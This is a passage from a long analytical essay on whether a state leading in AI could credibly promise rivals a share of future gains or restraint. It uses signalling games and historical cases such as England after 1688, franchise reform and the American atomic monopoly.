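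In the repeated game, a leader with an income of 10,000 would keep paying a tenth of it only if the value of willing partners, *v*, were at least about 1,053 a year. If *v* were 20, as before, reputation would support a payment of only 0.19 per cent. Some leaders may put a high value on admiration, foreign ideas and the company of free societies, which machines can't easily replace. Physical supplies that the leader can't replace would also raise *v*, but they are a separate source of leverage. To support a promised percentage, *v* has to grow as fast as the total does, whereas a fixed payment needs only a fixed *v*.

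Perhaps the most practical reply is that the leader may expect its advantage to end. Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage, so a promise might need to hold only until then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader with that margin would expect to need other countries again.

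Suppose partners are worth nothing to the leader for *T* years and 20 a year after that, and that they will refuse to deal with a leader that has stopped paying. The leader then keeps paying *x* a year as long as *x* is no more than 20 × δ^*T*. With δ = 0.95, it would pay up to about 12 a year if its advantage lasted ten years, and about 4.3 if it lasted thirty. These sums are large enough to be useful as a fixed payment, and they suggest that a leader can have reason to keep its word even when punishment would come years later.

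The calculation assumes that the leader waits for its advantage to run out. It might instead use those years, and the money it saved by reneging, to make the advantage permanent. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the most it would pay would fall by at least half. A leader that expected to lose its advantage would have a strong motive to try.

The bargain also tends to lengthen the lead, because it asks the laggard to stop. If the laggard dismantles its laboratories and lets its engineers leave, the leader has much less reason to expect a rival to catch up. If the laggard only paused and could restart quickly, the leader's advantage would remain temporary, and the leader would have more to lose by damaging its reputation.

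## What a leader can signal before it gains the advantage

A leader that intends to keep its promise wants the laggard to know this while it can still act. Announcing the intention does little good, because a leader that planned to renege would announce the same thing. The honest leader needs a *costly signal*, an action that a dishonest leader would lose too much by copying. Patell and Guest ask whether any such signal could work for a country that expects a decisive strategic advantage. Their results concern the narrower promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but they are also relevant to a promise of future shares.

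### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways governments make their intentions believable. They can *tie their hands*, arranging to suffer later if they break their word, or *sink costs*, giving up something now that they cannot recover. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal.

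| Signal | When the sender pays | Everyday example | Diplomatic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Promising friends $100 if you smoke again | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish a government for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Taking a hard degree that has no bearing on the job, to impress an employer | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
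| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Signing a two-year lease with no way out | Running that base year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some or all of the cost by doing as it said | Packing your bags before threatening to move out | Building bomb shelters, which reduce the losses if war comes |

In most of Quek's examples, the sender makes a threat and recovers a reducible cost by carrying it out. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo Bay, which reduced what he stood to lose in a war and made his threat more believable. A promise of restraint must instead let the sender recover the cost by keeping the promise, as a tenant gets a deposit back by leaving the flat undamaged. Patell and Guest's version is escrow, in which the leader places assets with a third party and forfeits them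 if it breaks its word.

In 2017, Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about one country threatening another with war over territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at a cost of 10, while reducible costs did so at both 2 and 10. This favours deposits over other signals, but the participants were judging threats rather than promises, and neither country in the story was about to become too strong to punish.

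### The signalling game

In Patell and Guest's game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses a signal. The laggard sees the signal and decides whether to attack now, while it still can. If the laggard holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Patell and Guest write the payoffs as letters, but I use invented numbers here for clarity. Suppose a war now costs each side 10. If the leader later exploits its advantage, the laggard loses 40, an aggressive leader gains 50 and a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader doesn't use its advantage, both sides get zero. Without a signal, the laggard attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 25 per cent likely to be aggressive, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than the 10 it would lose in a war.

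### Why spending money doesn't reveal intentions

The laggard cannot use a sunk cost to tell the restrained leader from the aggressive one. If only the restrained leader paid it, the laggard would attack only a leader that had not paid. The aggressive leader would then do better by paying too, because it would avoid the war and later take its 50.

The restrained leader gains less from being believed than the aggressive one, because its only gain is avoiding war. It will therefore give up at most 10 for the laggard's trust. The aggressive leader will give up as much as 60, so it would match any sacrifice the restrained leader is willing to make. In this game, giving up 30 would even look suspicious, since a restrained leader would rather fight the war.

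Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage. Quek adds that a sender can sometimes stop paying its instalments, and may then need another penalty to make the payments believable. The yearly payments in a guarantee are like this, because the laggard's worry is that the leader will stop making them.

Signals of goodwill can work in other settings. According to Kydd (2000), reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. A Soviet leader planning an invasion would have lost a lot by withdrawing the troops he needed for it. Spending money would not limit what an AI leader could do with its advantage. Slowing its own programme or giving the laggard real capability would,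 so an aggressive leader would lose more by taking these steps than a restrained one. But the leader would also give up part of its lead, which even an honest leader may be unwilling to do.

### How large the penalty must be

A leader that ties its hands faces a penalty only if it exploits its advantage. If an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominance and the penalty is 40, it still exploits and comes out 10 ahead. If the penalty is 50 or more, it gains nothing by exploiting, and the laggard can safely hold back without knowing which type of leader it faces. Patell and Guest's condition is that the penalty be at least as large as the aggressive leader's gain from dominance. The same condition applies to reducible costs, but with those the leader has already handed over the money, so nobody has to be willing and able to punish it later.

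Even a sufficient penalty normally leaves the laggard unsure whether the leader is aggressive or restrained, because an aggressive leader would rather accept the penalty than be attacked. Patell and Guest find one exception. Suppose an aggressive leader fears that its rival will catch up if it leaves the advantage unused, and counts this prospect as a loss of at least 10, the same as its loss from a war now. If the penalty is also at least 60, which is the gain from dominance plus the loss from war, the aggressive leader prefers an immediate war to accepting the penalty. Only a restrained leader then sends the signal. The laggard therefore learns which type it faces, but if the leader is aggressive, the laggard learns this just before attacking.

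*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives further reasons to think that audience costs, the usual penalty for a broken promise, protect assurances poorly. Unlike Takei's experiment, most of those it cites found audience costs weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Honest reassurance is also risky, because a state that cuts its forces to show goodwill becomes more exposed to third parties, whereas one that builds them up to show resolve becomes stronger. Restrained governments may therefore send only weak signals, which aggressive ones can easily copy.

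Governments may also refuse to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoided tying their hands during the Cold War and since because they wanted to be able to stay out of the wrong war. He is writing about commitments to fight, and a promise not to dominate anyone carries less risk of drawing a state into the wrong war. But a leader would still give up freedom of action in a future it can't foresee, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be large enough to hurt.

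### The power shift problem

The signal must still work after the leader has become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. Part of the difficulty, as with reputation, is that good behaviour proves little while a government is constrained. Yoder writes that in the early 2000s American observers could not tell whether China cooperated because of its aims or only because it needed to keep growing without opposition. With AI, the United States would be the rising power, and Beijing would have the same difficulty judging American aims. AI's many uses make this harder, because the same data centre could serve medicine or weapons design, and a leader with hostile aims would emphasise its medical uses.

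The other part is the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, when wealth grew from 100 units to 10,000, the utility that a leader with logarithmic utility lost from a fixed payment of 10 fell by a factor of about 100. A fixed penalty of 10 would weaken by the same factor, while dominance might remain just as appealing.

The penalty would have to be 1,000 units to hurt the leader as much as before, and the leader doesn't have that much when the laggard must decide. The leader could only promise to raise the penalty as it grew richer, and the laggard would have to trust that promise too. Patell and Guest suspect that any sum politicians would agree to put at risk today may do little to restrain a country with powerful AI.

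### How much reassurance a doubtful laggard needs

So far the laggard has been sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one against them. The laggard doesn't need to be certain of its safety. It holds back as long as

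chance of being dominated ≤ cost of war now ÷ loss from being dominated,

which is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent, with the numbers above.

Suppose the laggard sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then obtain it. Even if the laggard is sure that the leader is aggressive, its chance of being dominated is 30 per cent, only slightly above the threshold, so a modest penalty can be enough to make it hold back. If the laggard thinks dominance could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the leader, with every value equally likely, a penalty of 20 would deter a fifth of the possible leaders. This would lower the chance of being dominated to 24 per cent, and the laggard would hold back. If it were certain that the leader would gain the advantage, the penalty would have to be 75.

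This is why Patell and Guest think several weak measures might together be enough. They list regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, more congressional oversight of secret weapons and first strikes, and rules about respecting sovereignty in the documents that guide AI systems' behaviour. Diplomacy is mostly *cheap talk*, statements a government can make without giving anything up, but it can still shift another government's estimate by a few points and show whether the reassurance is working. The calculation assumes that the leader's aims don't change.

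AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. That follows if governments are almost sure that superintelligence brings dominance. OscarD put the chance of dominance above 50 per cent, but a reader who had looked into the question put it below 10 per cent. A laggard that agreed with the reader would be under the 25 per cent threshold before the leader had signalled anything. The disagreement over assurances is therefore largely about how likely dominance is, and the laggard's own estimate is the one that matters.

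Attempts to reassure rivals can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon changed its rules for secret programmes to cover weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close. In the example, if the penalty of 20 came with news that raised the laggard's estimate of the probability that dominance is possible from 50 to 70 per cent, the laggard would face a 34 per cent chance of being dominated and would attack.

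American officials and politicians are already raising these estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads everyone. It also notes that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Such statements suggest to Beijing that winning the race would be decisive and that Washington expects to win it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so governments may judge the balance of power very differently. An uncertain laggard may therefore overestimate the danger, and even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make it quick to act in a crisis.

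The laggard can make the leader's signals easier to read. Yoder (2019) modelled a declining state that applies limited containment, short of war, however friendly the rising state appears (*Hedging for Better Bets*). A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation is better evidence of its aims. Schram and Yoder found in *Putting Yourself Out There* that when the declining state can respond with limited measures instead of war, the rising state can show its intentions by choosing not to challenge it. If the laggard gave up every means of limited pressure as part of the bargain, it would find the leader's later behaviour harder to interpret.

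### When the promise is a share

In the game, a restrained leader loses nothing by keeping a promise not to attack, so even a small penalty is enough to make it keep that promise. But almost any leader is better off breaking a promise to pay and keeping the money. If the promised share is worth 30 to the leader, even a restrained leader will pay only if the penalty for not paying is at least 30, unless it wants to give. An aggressive leader that could dominate the laggard and stop paying at the same time would gain 80, so the penalty would have to be at least 80. Nonpayment is also harder to spot than an attack, because the leader can hide its gains.

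The laggard's doubts also help the leader less with a guarantee than with avoiding an attack. To avoid an attack, the leader only needs the laggard not to start a war that might ruin it. If the laggard's loss from a nuclear war were 36 instead of 10, it would hold back even if it thought it had almost a 90 per cent chance of being dominated. A leader offering a guarantee needs the laggard to give up its AI programme, and continuing that programme is far less harmful to the laggard than war. In the earlier example of an evenly matched race for 10,000 units, a laggard offered half would stop only if it saw at least a 54 per cent chance of being paid. A laggard that doubts AI will produce enormous wealth also has less reason to give up its programme for a percentage of that wealth.

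Paying part of the share early helps more. Suppose the leader gives the laggard 4 as long as it doesn't attack. The laggard will then accept up to a 35 per cent chance of being dominated, rather than 25, because holding back earns it 4 and saves it the 10 that an attack would cost. That is enough for the 30 per cent chance in the earlier example, even without a penalty. An aggressive leader would pay the 4 too, so the laggard learns nothing about the leader's intentions, but it already has the money. The leader can make early payments only from what it owns before the gains arrive.

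## How states have bound themselves through institutions

A leader that sends a costly signal can still break its promise if it accepts the loss. Some rulers have gone further and given other people the power to stop them. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a ruler can become believable by building a record of keeping agreements or by accepting rules that prevent the ruler from breaking them. They have very seldom seen the first method work, because wars and debts eventually push rulers into breaking their word. The second method requires more than a law, because some group must also want to punish a breach and must hold something the ruler can't easily do without.

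### The English Crown and its lenders

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I made London lend him almost £100,000 for a year at 10 per cent. When the year ended he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent, and returned the money only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II partly repudiated debts of more than £1 million.

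In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne and Parliament gave it to William and Mary. Afterward, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Parliament gained the right to audit spending, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also began setting aside particular taxes in advance to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop paying out, so a defaulting king would have had trouble using the money he had just borrowed.

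Parliament could also let the king's taxes lapse. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six, and then for a few years at a time. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, calculates what share of each king's yearly income Parliament could threaten to cut off, giving less weight to taxes with later expiry dates. The share was 7 per cent for James and 69 per cent for William.

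The last resort was to remove the king, as Parliament's side had done to Charles I and James II. The threat was credible because the king was militarily weak. North and Weingast think the revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. After 1688 the law forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox points out that a king who meant to use force would now have to break the law early, giving his opponents time to organise.

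Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, roughly 40 per cent of national income, and to £54 million by 1720. The first long-term loans of the 1690s cost the government 14 per cent a year. By the end of that decade it was paying 6 to 8 per cent, and by the 1730s 3 per cent.

Critics accept that rates fell but doubt that the new constitution was the cause. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. Cox answers that other measures show a sharp break. Tax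 receipts averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685, and were more than double that by 1695 and triple by 1700.

These findings are fairly consistent, since Parliament soon trusted a king it could control, while investors took decades to treat him as a safe borrower. A laggard in an AI race would be in the investors' position and would have a few years at most to judge the leader's new laws.

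Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, offers another reason why credibility came slowly. Most members of Parliament owned land, and a default would have let them cut land taxes. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the House of Commons, but they were safe when the Whig party was strong, because Whig landowners voted for repayment in return for the financiers' support on war, religion and the royal succession. In 1710 the rival Tory party took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons. The Bank of England's shares fell by 20 per cent within months, and the government had to pay more to borrow. The next year it made holders of short-term navy debt accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead. In Stasavage's regression, which uses few observations, interest rates are about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses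 than when the Tories did. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007) he concludes that the financial revolution was secure only from 1715, when the Whigs began a long period in power.

A foreign rival would have no members in the leader's legislature and perhaps no party that needed its support. Giving such a legislature more power could make default easier. According to Stasavage, one proposal for limited government in France in 1715 was meant to help the state repudiate its debts.

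A seat can also lose its value while its owner still holds it. The early Stuarts doubled the number of lay peers in the House of Lords by selling titles, which left each existing lord with less influence. In 1712 Queen Anne created 12 Tory peers, and the Whigs lost their majority. A laggard that accepted votes in a body governing AI would therefore need a rule against adding members.

### Votes as a promise about future taxes

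In nineteenth-century Britain, a rich minority gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way to make a promise to share wealth believable. When revolt threatens, the elite can offer to share some of its wealth, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. If they get the vote, they can set taxes themselves in later years. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

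With invented numbers, suppose a poor person earns 10 a year and could get at most 5 more from taxes on the rich. A revolution would leave that person as well off as a steady 13 a year, and next year counts 95 per cent as much as this one. If the elite pays only in years when it fears a revolt, and the chance of such a year is *q*, then in a dangerous year the poor can expect the equivalent of a steady

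10.25 + 4.75*q*.

This reaches 13 when *q* is about 58 per cent. If revolt threatens more often than that, occasional payments are enough to prevent it. If it threatens less often, the elite has to give the poor the vote, which is worth a steady 15 to them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) records that they later corrected the proposition behind the cut-off, so 58 per cent is best taken as an illustration. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded them a share of the economics prize, says inefficient institutions often survive because of a commitment problem.

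The laggard in an AI bargain resembles the poor when *q* is very low. It is most threatening before it stops its programme and may never be as threatening again. Payments that depend on the leader's fear would soon end, so on this reasoning the laggard should ask for control over the gains while it can still threaten the leader.

After 1832 only 813,000 people could vote in Britain, out of a population of about 24 million. The reform of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and the reform of 1884 doubled it. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the tax system became more progressive. In Sweden redistribution began only after the country became fully democratic, around 1920.

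Researchers disagree about how much fear of revolution led elites to extend the vote. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies in 1830 and 1831, and linked nearby riots to support for reformers at the 1831 election. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studied how members of Parliament voted on the Reform Bill and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support also played an important role. Some members backed reform because their counties would gain seats. Unrest in towns had some influence, but rural unrest had none. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined every democratization since 1800 and found that deliberate choices to share power may help explain up to about a third. In the rest, rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent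 democracy.

The link from votes to taxes is also weaker than the British figures suggest. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage's study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, compared the effects of wider suffrage and mass mobilization for war. According to the political science site Good Authority, they found that mass warfare did more than universal suffrage to bring about progressive taxation. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later work in New Rambler Review, reports that top income tax rates rose from 4 to 63 per cent between 1913 and 1920 in advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 per cent in those that did not. Governments seem to have taxed the rich most heavily when they needed millions of other people to fight.

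New voters could punish a breach by voting a government out, and if it ignored the result they could strike, riot or refuse to serve. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. But France gave all men the vote in 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

### American restraint after 1945

The third case is closer to the AI bargain because the promises crossed borders. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry writes that a state left powerful by a great war can dominate other states, withdraw, or offer them a settlement in which it accepts limits on its power and they accept its leadership. He argues that the United States largely chose the settlement after 1945. It joined the NATO alliance, stationed troops in Europe, and worked through the International Monetary Fund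 (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations. Its open political system also let allied governments see policy being made and lobby against it.

In Ikenberry's account, the leading state accepts these limits because it expects its advantage to fade, and rules that others rely on can keep serving its interests after it has weakened. Governments, armies and companies build their plans around the institutions, so leaving becomes harder each year.

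Allies could punish a breach by the United States. They could close American bases, as France did when it told American troops to leave in 1966. They could also refuse to help contain the Soviet Union, and their central banks could exchange dollars for American gold. These sanctions were useful because the United States needed allies, but they had limits. When President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, no ally could make him start again.

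Realists, who think that power drives relations between states, take 1971 as typical. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. The founding rules give him some support. The United States has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions, and NATO's treaty lets each member decide what help to send an ally under attack. But NATO outlived the Soviet threat that had brought it together, which supports Ikenberry, since many realists had expected the alliance to fall apart.

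Even on Ikenberry's reading, American restraint mainly benefited allies, whom Washington needed. The Soviet Union did get a veto in the UN Security Council, and in 1946 the United States made it an offer on atomic energy, but it refused the terms. The veto can keep the Council from authorising a war but can't prevent the war itself, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new authorisation. An AI leader that expected its advantage to be permanent would also lack the motive Ikenberry gives for accepting limits.

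### Which sanctions would survive advanced AI

In all three cases the beneficiaries kept something the ruler wanted. English lenders and taxpayers had money, workers had votes and labour, and American allies had territory and armies.

Control over a government's money would probably be the first constraint to weaken. North and Weingast note that medieval kings generally honoured their debts until a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale. Charles I governed without Parliament throughout the 1630s, when higher customs duties almost balanced his budget. By Cox's measure, Parliament could threaten 69 per cent of William III's income. If he had also received ten times his whole income from a source beyond Parliament's reach, that share would have fallen to about 6 per cent, slightly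 below the figure for James II. A government whose own AI systems earned most of its income would be in that position. If the income belonged to private companies, the legislature could still tax it and keep its hold on the executive, at least while the companies obeyed the law.

Labour and military service would give people less leverage as machines took over the work. If Scheve and Stasavage are right that governments raised taxes on the rich because they needed mass armies, an army of machines would remove much of the pressure to do so. Votes could keep their power longer, since a law can keep elections going however few workers the economy needs. But an election binds a ruler only if soldiers, police and officials act on the result. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, while an AI system's refusal would depend on who trained it and who can change its instructions.

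Arms and territory can serve as sanctions even if the leader no longer needs anyone's work or credit. A rival that keeps weapons able to reach the leader still has a sanction, however rich the leader becomes, unless new defences make the weapons useless. Territory gives a laggard leverage if the leader has something valuable on it, such as bases, mines or data centres. These are also the only old sanctions that a foreign laggard could hold without help from inside the leading state, because it wouldn't vote in the leader's elections or sit in its legislature, and the leader might not need its loans by the time payment was due.

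### Laws an AI-leading state could pass

If the laggard can't punish the leader, the leader's domestic institutions might restrain it instead. A legislature would act for its own reasons, as Parliament did in 1688, and foreigners would benefit as a side effect. Patell and Guest propose several reforms of this kind in the United States to support a promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

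Their most direct proposal would give Congress more control over a first strike, meaning an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration said it needed no approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

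Bills to tighten these rules in 2014, 2021 and 2023 all failed. Patell and Guest also found a gap in the 2014 bill that would matter for AI. The bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long, but a first strike by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

Covert action, in which the government hides its role, is a second way around Congress. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins and within 48 hours of approving it. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight senior members, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. If the president gives no prior notice, the law requires a report only "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed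 indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline, ending the 180-day renewal, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation could amount to a use of force.

New weapons designed by AI might also be hidden in Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most restricted category of secret work. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each relevant congressional committee learn the details. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. It could include the official in charge of defence policy, who would help oversee the programmes, in talks with rivals.

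The table compares these proposals with two others that relate more directly to sharing the gains. A *treaty* would put the promise into law, and a *statutory fund* would hold part of the proceeds from AI for named beneficiaries.

| Reform | What it would add | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate | A public text with support from both parties | The president, by withdrawing; Congress, by passing a later law that conflicts with it |
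| Approval by Congress before a first strike | A second body that could refuse | Congress, by repeal; a president could also deny that an action falls under the law |
| Earlier and wider notice of covert action | More people able to object or leak in time | Congress, by repeal; a president could also fail to report |
| No reporting waivers for AI weapons | Less chance of a secret weapon that no opponent of the president knows about | The Pentagon, if the ban is only policy; Congress, if it is law |
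| A fund that owns shares in AI companies or a percentage of their revenue | Money set aside before it reaches the yearly budget | Congress, by changing the beneficiaries or taking back the assets |

Legislators who want to limit the president regardless of what China thinks could support the reforms on first strikes and secrecy, so the reforms would still have defenders after the bargain was over, as the English settlement did. The reforms would make an attack slower and harder to hide, which would help a laggard that fears for its survival, but none would make the leader pay anything.

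A treaty could promise payment, but the U.S. Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress passes a law to spend it. If Congress had to vote the money each year, the laggard's share would need a new majority each time. In England, short grants of revenue to the Crown protected Parliament because Parliament decided whether to renew them, but here the payer would make that decision rather than the laggard.

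A statutory fund would avoid the yearly vote if the law gave it the assets outright and required it to pay a fixed percentage. Parliament did something similar in the 1690s when it set aside taxes for lenders, which left the king less discretion over whether to pay. Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from oil money, is also similar. A 1976 constitutional amendment protects its principal, but ordinary law governs the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Residents could punish him at the next election, but a foreign government could not. Putting the foreign share in the US Constitution would protect it from an ordinary majority, but an amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

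## Promises made during the American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Before and during those years it made two offers that resemble a guarantee of future shares. It promised Britain, which had merged its bomb project into the American one, that the two countries would keep working together after the war. It also offered the Soviet Union, which was still trying to build a bomb, a system of international control under which the United States would eventually give up its own weapons. Neither country had a vote in Congress or a court to appeal to, and each would have to do its part before the United States did.

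### The promise to Britain

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, but wartime shortages led it to pause the work and send its experts to join the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from the early nuclear years for technologies such as AI. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed terms at Quebec in August 1943. According to the preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, Atomic Archive), large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted resources, so the United States was paying far more of the cost.

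The State Department official Gordon Arneson later summarised the terms in a memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The two countries would share research fully, but a joint committee would have to approve each exchange of information about building and running large plants. Churchill gave up any claim to industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair and just", which left the United States to decide the size of the share it owed.

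In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short note. The note provided that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses of atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end the arrangement alone.

Roosevelt died the following April. American officials had no authenticated text of the note, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the note that a trusted officer had flown out to him. Someone who didn't know that "tube alloys" was the code name for the bomb had apparently filed the American copy with naval papers. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*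 (1943), lists the Quebec text as a government paper of 1954, eleven years after the two leaders signed it.

Truman renewed the promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material, and asked for American help. American officials objected that the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement, and that the publicity could damage the coming talks on international control. They also disliked the idea of plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack.

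According to Arneson, Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less in areas that would benefit Britain. Truman answered that the words he had signed covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise. Truman's reading had some basis, since the Quebec terms had also treated plants separately from research.

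The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, forbade the sharing that Britain thought it had been promised, as Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. Most members of Congress didn't know that the law would break a promise, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept the promise secret. The secrecy had protected the bomb project, but it also left Britain with almost no defenders in Congress.

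Britain did have uranium ore that Washington wanted. In July 1946 the two governments had provisionally agreed to divide new ore equally. Ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short, and in November 1947 American officials reopened talks, mainly to get more of it. Under a January 1948 understanding, the United States received most of the ore and British stocks fell to what current work required. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The understanding also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to withhold consent to an American use of the bomb. Arneson, writing for the American side, conceded that Washington shared less than London would have liked.

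Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement that July. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener to pool research, so the British bomb was not the only cause. Britain regained its share by building its own weapons, which reversed Roosevelt's bargain, under which it had earned a share by giving up a separate programme.

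### The offer to the Soviet Union

The Hyde Park note also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek an international agreement on controlling it. The physicist Niels Bohr had recently urged both leaders to approach the Soviet Union about such an agreement, warning of an arms race. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government came to support the idea. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for international control, and in January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to achieve it.

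One of their reasons was that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) developed this argument into a plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whose formal title is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They were five consultants under David Lilienthal, working for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. They expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The United States therefore had the motive that Ikenberry describes for accepting limits.

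The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police government-run atomic plants. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, while states kept safer activities such as medical research. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know and could turn to the plants on theirs.

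Once complete, this arrangement would have relied much less on American good faith, because every major power would have had some means of responding to a breach. It had technical weaknesses. For example, the consultants hoped to treat reactor fuel so that nobody could readily make bombs from it, but this did not work. The larger problem was how to reach the arrangement when one country had all the bombs.

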